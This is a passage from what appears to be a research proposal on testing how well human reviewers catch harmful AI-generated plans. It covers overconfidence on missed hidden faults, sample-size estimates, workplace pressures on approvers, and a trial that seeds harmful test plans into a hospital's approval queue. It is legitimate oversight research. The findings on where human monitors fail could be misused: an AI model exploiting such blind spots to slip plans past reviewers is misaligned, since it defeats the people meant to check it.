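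Confidence ratings would be worth collecting, but not as a measure of success. In the Python study, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the hidden faults they missed. Time was more informative, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

#### Size and limits

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose one display leads people to approve 55% of harmful plans and another 45%. With six harmful plans per person, and some people consistently more cautious than others, researchers would need roughly 130 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six groups would require nearly 800 professionals. A smaller first experiment would compare only the named-harms, combination and text-only groups, since they have the same information about the rates of harm. Researchers should fix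 their main comparisons and exclusion rules in advance, as Yan did for exclusions.

A good display may still fail in a real hospital. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites Sterz and colleagues' argument that overseers need four things: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over their own attention, and the intention to oversee well. A display mainly provides information. In the experiment, people could reject a plan without annoying anyone, and their pay would give them a reason to try. In a hospital, a head of IT who understands the 1% perfectly may still approve the plan because the director wants the new system by Monday.

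The last step would therefore be a workplace trial. With the staff's general consent, a hospital could occasionally put a harmful test plan into its real approval queue, much as Anthropic's study inserted a dangerous command into ordinary work. The system would block the plan from running even if someone approved it.
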